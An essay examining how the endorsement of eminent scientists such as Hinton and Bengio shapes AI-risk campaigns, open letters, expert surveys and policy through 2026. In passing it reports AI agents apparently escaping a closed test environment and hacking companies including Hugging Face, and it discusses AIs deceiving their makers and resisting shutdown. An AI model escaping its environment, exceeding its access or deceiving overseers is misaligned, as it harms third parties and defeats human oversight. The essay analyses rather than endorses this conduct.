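The statement's introduction said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the signatures were meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. This is the last step of the mechanism, where scientists who already agree find it safer to say so. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded that his government was looking at the statement very carefully.

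Hinton and Bengio probably deserve some of the credit for the difference between Sunak's reply and the laughter at the White House. But Yudkowsky had predicted near-certain death, while the statement only called for attention to a risk. Three chief executives had also signed it, and the *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders" in its headline, although two professors headed the list.

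### Scientists as authors and chair

Signing a letter takes a minute. Some senior academics have also put their names to longer work, for which readers can hold them responsible.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* appeared in *Science* in May 2024, the day before a summit of governments on AI in Seoul. It called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The first three of its 25 authors were Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners. Third from the end was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate who had died that March. The last two were Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, both early-career researchers. Under the usual conventions of machine learning papers, this order would suggest that Bengio did most of the work and Mindermann was the senior supervisor.

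Later writers invoke the same people indirectly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) begins its abstract with a separate 2024 warning by "international scientists, including Turing Award recipients", that no AI system should improve itself without human approval, but the abstract does not name the scientists.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most official of these documents. The British government set it up after its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and asked Bengio to chair it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, published in February, and over 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, though most people know it as Bengio's report.

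Yoshua Bengio gave the International AI Safety Report much more than his name, because as chair he had to settle what the text said and defend it afterwards. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so he can't use it to call for a pause or a ban, whatever he thinks of them.

### Laureates, politicians and a prince

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in" (text reproduced on the blog reallyducksoup, 2025). The introduction reused the 2023 wording about creating common knowledge, this time of the growing number of people "who oppose a rush to superintelligence". The organisers also cited a poll in which 64 per cent agreed with them and 5 per cent supported the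 status quo.

By then Hinton had also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for his research on neural networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted four other Nobel laureates among the supporters, along with dozens of professors, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, about six former members of Congress, three members of the European Parliament, Richard Branson, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

Prince Harry has no special knowledge of superintelligence, but the statement's second condition concerns public support, and his opinion on that counts as much as Hinton's. However, celebrities draw attention away from the scientists. The Associated Press, for example, led its headline with Harry and Meghan.

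### Hinton in September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders then invited members of Congress to a private briefing on 16 September. In the Axios article *Scoop: Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing*, Curi (2026) described the three speakers: Hinton as the "Godfather of AI", Tegmark as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra as one of the independent researchers who had investigated the hacking. In his letter to colleagues, Sanders promised "some of the leading experts in the world" and cited a post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was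 due to speak.

Cotra knew the most about the incident that prompted the meeting, but the coverage afterwards was nearly all about Hinton. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) introduced him in its first sentence as a Nobel laureate, a computer scientist and the "Godfather of AI", and reported his estimate that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act.

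HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) observes that the international press now routinely gives both Hinton's prize and his nickname. It adds that the closed session at the Capitol was a briefing, not a hearing, so there was no transcript and no sworn testimony. The public therefore couldn't read Hinton's arguments to the politicians and had to rely on his remarks to reporters, other participants' accounts and his titles.

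Twelve days later, 22 authors published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They used "intelligence explosion" to mean years of AI progress happening in months or less. They asked governments to put auditors inside AI companies, prepare ways to limit the speed of progress, and plan for emergencies.

Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, is the first author, and Christoph Winter, who founded the Institute for Law & AI, is the second. Hinton is fifth and Bengio seventh. Near them in the list are Andrew Barto, another Turing Award winner, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's page shows eleven names, an ellipsis, one more name and "et al.", so it omits about half the authors.

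The order on the paper is more candid than the one in *Science*, but it made little difference to the press.

- Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, wrote for The Next Web under a page title that began "Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists".
- Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, credited the paper to "AI pioneers" in the Axios headline.
- HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, from Romania, credited the "godfathers of AI", though it told readers that LeCun, the third of them, had taken no part.
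- 최 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, explained to readers of a Korean newspaper that the Turing Award is computing's Nobel Prize.
- 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, for a Chinese financial site, presented it as "AI godfather" Hinton's first paper on the subject.

Descriptions that fit a few authors also get applied to the rest. 董 describes all 22 authors as top AI scientists, but they include Hilary Greaves, a philosopher, and Anton Korinek, an economist. Readers may also think the authors' employers endorse the paper. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. Journalists still reported their job titles, since their signatures were wanted because of their jobs.

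### A letter without professors

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, drew on the authority of AI company employees rather than senior academics. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Guidelight AI Standards and the advocacy group Encode AI among those who helped to organise it.

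akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. The organisers didn't list people alphabetically. The chief scientists of Thinking Machines and OpenAI came first, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was seventh. Chris Olah, who has no degree, was twelfth.

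The top entries on the list give job titles and employers, not professorships or prizes. Dawn Song is a Berkeley professor, and the Center for AI Safety listed her as one in 2023, but *Pacing the Frontier* lists her as a vice-president at Meta. In press coverage of the September paper, 董 placed her at Berkeley again. The same researcher can give a campaign the standing of an academic or of an insider, depending on which the organisers or journalists need.

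The organisers also used prestige from outside academia. The twenty-ninth signatory is listed as Roon, the name under which an OpenAI employee has a large social media following. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post in which he says he signed with his real name but the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

Insiders' signatures have a credibility that a Nobel Prize can't provide, because insiders can see how much of the research AI is already doing and were asking for a way to slow down an industry that pays them. Merton believed his laureates for much the same reason. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the signatories "America's AI architects".

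That label fits some of them better than others. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may know little more about automated research than an attentive outsider. The signatories are also a small share of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, compared signatures with LinkedIn employee counts and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz replies that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers, and the names at the top of the list support this.

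Politicians soon adopted the letter's vocabulary. In an open letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for initiatives to "pace the frontier".

### What the field gave up

The organisers of these statements attracted prominent signatories mostly by asking for less. The table compares what four of the statements demanded with the support each had inside the companies.

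| Statement | What it asked for | Support inside frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | Some DeepMind researchers, but not the head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | The heads of all three |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Two current employees, at OpenAI and Anthropic, by SiliconANGLE's count |
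| July 2026 | Government support for tools that could slow development later | More than 1,100 employees on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive |

Many insiders signed the two mild statements, but few signed the two strict ones. The wording can't explain all of this difference, because other things changed between 2023 and 2026, especially after OpenAI's agents hacked other companies.

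Organisers settle for mild wording because it attracts more names. Suppose five famous scientists would sign statements up to strengths of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 3 on a ten-point scale. A statement of strength 3 gets all five names, one of strength 6 gets three, and one of strength 9 gets one. If organisers want to maximise strength multiplied by names, they choose strength 6, which scores 18, compared with 15 for strength 3 and 9 for strength 9. The two scientists who think the danger is greater then sign a statement weaker than their beliefs, and readers can't tell them from the one who agrees with it exactly.

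Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, which he thought was "softpedaling". He objected, for example, to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader might take to mean today's hacking incidents while a signatory had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because he thought stronger wording would not have attracted the same people. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also found the language careful and slightly vague. Soares and Mowshowitz may both be right, since a vague sentence can be the best one available and still mislead readers.

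The field also can't control what eminent supporters say when they speak for themselves. After the September briefing, Hinton compared the Hugging Face hack to a "little Chernobyl" and told reporters, "We need to slow down." But the paper he co-wrote calls for agreements to pace progress "if needed". A newspaper reader who saw both under the same Nobel laureate's name could easily think that Chan, Winter and all their co-authors wanted an immediate slowdown.

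Famous people also tend to get more of the credit, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated a similar idea in 2008. 董 nevertheless calls the September paper the most systematic and weighty formal study of the idea so far, and attributes it to Hinton. In this case, the less famous people had arranged this themselves and presumably thought it was worthwhile.

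Transformer argues that the safety community gave up academia's "inherited legitimacy" when it built its own institutions. Its public campaigns have recovered some of that legitimacy by relying on a few individuals, most often Hinton, Bengio and Russell. This makes the field's warnings easier to dismiss when another eminent scientist disagrees. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so an editor who wants to dismiss their warnings can quote his disagreement.

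## Should the support of senior academics persuade anyone, and what has it changed?

Quoting LeCun against Hinton and Bengio shows that three eminent scientists disagree, but not which of them is right. It helps to know why Hinton and Bengio became worried, because both had worked on neural networks for decades without much fear of where the work would lead.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

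When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind partly by comparing computers with brains. Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* summarises the argument from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share exactly what they have learned. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries about 39 bits per second. Someone who talked for eight hours a day for a year would transmit about 50 megabytes, which a fast link in a data centre carries in under a tenth of a second. Hinton therefore expects that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would soon surpass it. His argument does not address whether such machines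 would harm anyone.

Bengio took longer to change his mind. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of AI whose goals differ from theirs. He understood the argument but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and carried on with his research. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 reasoned better still, although he suspected that its developers had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. His own papers had argued that such systems lacked something necessary for deliberate reasoning.

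Yoshua Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

### What their opinion is worth

Few people understand neural networks better than Hinton and Bengio, so they are good judges of the technical parts of a forecast of extinction from AI. The forecast also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave. For example, someone might give an 80 per cent chance that developers build superhuman AI, a 50 per cent chance that they then fail to control it, and a 25 per cent chance that nobody contains the failure in time, which multiply to 10 per cent. Someone who agrees about the first two but puts the last at 2.5 per cent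 arrives at 1 per cent, and a career in neural networks doesn't help much in deciding which of those last estimates is better.

Defenders of deference can point out that historians and political scientists have never seen such a case either. That is a reason for everyone to be less certain, but not to prefer a computer scientist's guess about governments.

Both men also misjudged the pace of their own field for most of their careers, as other published researchers have, though the two men noticed this and said so. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the sociology of technology predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step away. Hinton fits the prediction. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable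 estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

The 10 per cent figure was already in the news when Hinton accepted it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had just put the risk above 10 per cent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an estimate he had worked out on his own. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reported that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, "says that there is a 10 per cent chance", and left out his doubts.

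The two men's sincerity is easier to establish, because people are more believable when what they say would count against them if true, as with Merton's laureates. Bengio told Time, for its profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that his change of mind was like discovering that he had been "building a bomb". He wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he would like someone to convince him that he need not worry.

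Hinton and Bengio may have lost little by speaking out. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and no longer needed a job, and Bengio has since become the chair of an official international report. Neither could have counted on such an outcome in the spring of 2023, when academics who talked about extinction risked looking foolish. Their willingness to take that risk makes it unlikely that they were promoting AI or protecting an employer, but they could be sincere and still wrong.

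The agreement among Russell, Hinton and Bengio is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bengio credits both Russell's book and Hinton's talk, so the three are not separate sources. But Bengio's agreement still adds some evidence, because he evidently checked the argument. He had known Russell's case for about three years before he acted on it, and the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anybody could test, finally moved him to act.

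Bengio doesn't think people need to settle the probability before taking precautions. He cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought a careful scientist should play it down. Szilard thought a careful person should assume it would happen and prepare. Bengio thinks Fermi's kind of caution is right for a scientific paper but that decisions call for Szilard's. His argument would persuade many people at 10 per cent and far fewer at one in a million, so the probability still matters.

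### LeCun's dissent

LeCun has set out his objections in interviews and on social media over several years. He thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects other designs to reach it eventually, but he doesn't think the resulting machines would want power. In his view, people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers can give a machine its goals and limits and improve them step by step, as they improved jet engines.

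LeCun's first objection is mainly about timing. He still holds it, but Bengio gave up a similar view about missing ingredients after GPT-4.

The standard reply to his second objection is that a machine needn't want power for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21 per cent of the AI experts surveyed had heard of the term, and the least concerned tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Some academics may be unworried because they haven't come across the arguments, though worried people also have more reason to read them. LeCun knows this argument, since he debated it with Russell and Bengio on Facebook in 2019. He thinks designers can prevent the problem, while Russell and Bengio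 doubt that anybody knows how.

The comparison with jet engines depends on whether engineers can safely learn from failures. Jet engine designers could run an engine until it broke and then fix the design. People who fear losing control of AI think that one failure of a capable enough system might be too large to recover from.

LeCun has interests too. He worked for Meta until late 2025 and has since founded a company to develop a different kind of AI. He held his opinions about language models before he founded the company, so they may be why he founded it.

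Other eminent researchers are just as divided. Andrew Barto co-wrote *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with Hinton and Bengio. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Barto, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Sutton's disagreement is partly about which outcomes would be bad, which technical expertise cannot settle. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered between 60 and 80 per cent, while others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

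### How many scientists would organisers have to ask?

People who organise a letter approach scientists they expect to agree, and the list doesn't show who refused. Suppose only 10 per cent of eminent researchers are sympathetic and the organisers ask 20 of them, each of whom decides independently. The chance that none agrees is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, and the chance that exactly one agrees is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 27 per cent. The organisers therefore have a 61 per cent chance of finding at least two famous supporters for a view that 90 per cent of eminent researchers don't share.

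Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier laboratories. Among them, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

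The calculation doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio so well, because they are two of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award for neural networks, and nobody assembled that group to support a campaign on AI risk. If 10 per cent of such scientists were worried, and each made up his own mind, the chance that Hinton and Bengio would be worried and LeCun, the third winner, would not is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent. If half were worried, it would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. The pattern is about 14 times as likely in the second case, so it is evidence that concern is fairly common among such scientists.

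But Hinton and Bengio didn't make up their minds separately. If Hinton's change of mind raised Bengio's chance of being worried to 50 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second, the probabilities would become 4.5 and 18.8 per cent, and the ratio would fall to about four. Picking this group also involves some hindsight, since campaigners would have cited a different prize if its winners had agreed with them.

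Because signatories are a selected group, a list of them is useless for estimating how many scientists agree. One or two names are still enough to prove that some serious AI scientists are worried, however many others refused to sign.

### What researchers say when someone asks all of them

Surveys can test whether the views of famous academics are widely shared by inviting everyone on a list, such as all researchers with papers at the main conferences. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and includes a question on whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. *2022 ai expert survey results* reports that 49 per cent answered "more" or "much more" in 2016 and 69 per cent did in 2022. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the share was 68 per cent among 524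 conference authors who replied in autumn 2019.

The newest AI Impacts results were published in September 2026 but date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the share answering "more than now" had reached 72 per cent. Most of the increase had therefore happened by 2019, several years before Hinton and Bengio began their public warnings. Answers from different years are also hard to compare, because "more than now" means a larger amount when the field is bigger.

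The same survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. That rise may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. In December 2024 the share was 51 per cent with the versions of the question combined.

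The respondents were divided over Hinton's call to slow down. Asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower. Their forecasts are also shaky. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

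Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts wrote to replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Paul Christiano gave an example of how this could skew the results in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of the 2023 survey. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, and 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent risk, the true share would be about 20 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the 51 per cent of December 2024 would shrink to about 26. Even after this severe correction, the share would be well above the 10 per cent in the example about organisers.

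AI Impacts thinks the real bias is much smaller. Its *FAQ* on the 2023 survey explains that it paid respondents, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and lost few people partway through. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5 per cent, as everyone else. That is good evidence that the survey was not full of activists. But 5 per cent may also be what people say about something unlikely that they have hardly considered.

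Other critics object to the questions that surveys ask. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, while 4 per cent named alignment and control and 3 per cent named existential risk. In a separate question, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

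The two sides have also disputed each other's response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6 per cent, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent. Of the 99,516 people invited, the higher figure counts the 7,595 who started the survey, and the lower one counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed (4.3 per cent).

The findings are compatible, as Portfolio points out. A researcher can think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe some day and still worry most about fraud or lost jobs this year. But the comparison shows where the famous academics are unusual. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes similar criticism of Bengio at a NeurIPS event. He warned there that future AIs might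 deceive their makers and, according to the journalist Alex Reisner, did not mention how fake videos were already affecting public debate.

The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents the frontier laboratories, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, some at those laboratories. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Laboratory staff can see newer systems, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in their employers' products.

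Opinion may have shifted more recently. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026, in which nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause. The sample is small and differs from that of AI Impacts, so comparing the two surveys can't establish that opinion changed.

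### Effects on opinion, policy and research

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. A poll can't show whether Hinton, a film or a bad experience with a chatbot led people to believe this.

Two audience polls come closer to testing persuasion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people new to the subject changed their estimates most. However, the audience had chosen to come, and because everyone heard the same speakers, the result can't separate the effect of the speakers' standing from that of their arguments. When Bengio and Max Tegmark debated LeCun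 and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto in June 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed at the start that AI research posed an existential threat. By the end, a few per cent had moved to LeCun's side. The standing of speakers on one side may have little effect when their opponents are also eminent.

A proper test would give randomly chosen people the same warning, attributed to Hinton, a laboratory employee or nobody. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version, which an ordinary polling company can supply. No published study seems to have done this for AI risk, and timing alone can't show that the professors changed anybody's mind.

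The events of 2026 make timing an especially poor guide to what academics' support has changed. Insider.gr, in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that people who fear AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. It links their return to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, similar admissions by other companies, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Hinton had been giving much the same warning since 2023.

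Senior academics have clearly gained access to policymakers. Legislators in several countries have asked Bengio or Hinton to speak to them. Decisions that went their way because of them are harder to find. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a well-known Stanford professor, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked Li and others to advise him. He signed a milder law the following year. The academics may have helped SB 1047 pass the legislature, but technology companies were lobbying against it, and the governor could find eminent scientists on either side.

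Nobody seems to have counted how many academics took up safety research because of a senior colleague. They may also have done so because the systems improved, grants grew and companies began to hire. The 72 per cent who want more safety research didn't say that they would do any. Bengio is the best-documented case of someone who changed course, and he now leads LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer forms of AI. Russell's book made him aware of the danger in 2019, but he didn't change his own research until he had seen what ChatGPT could do.
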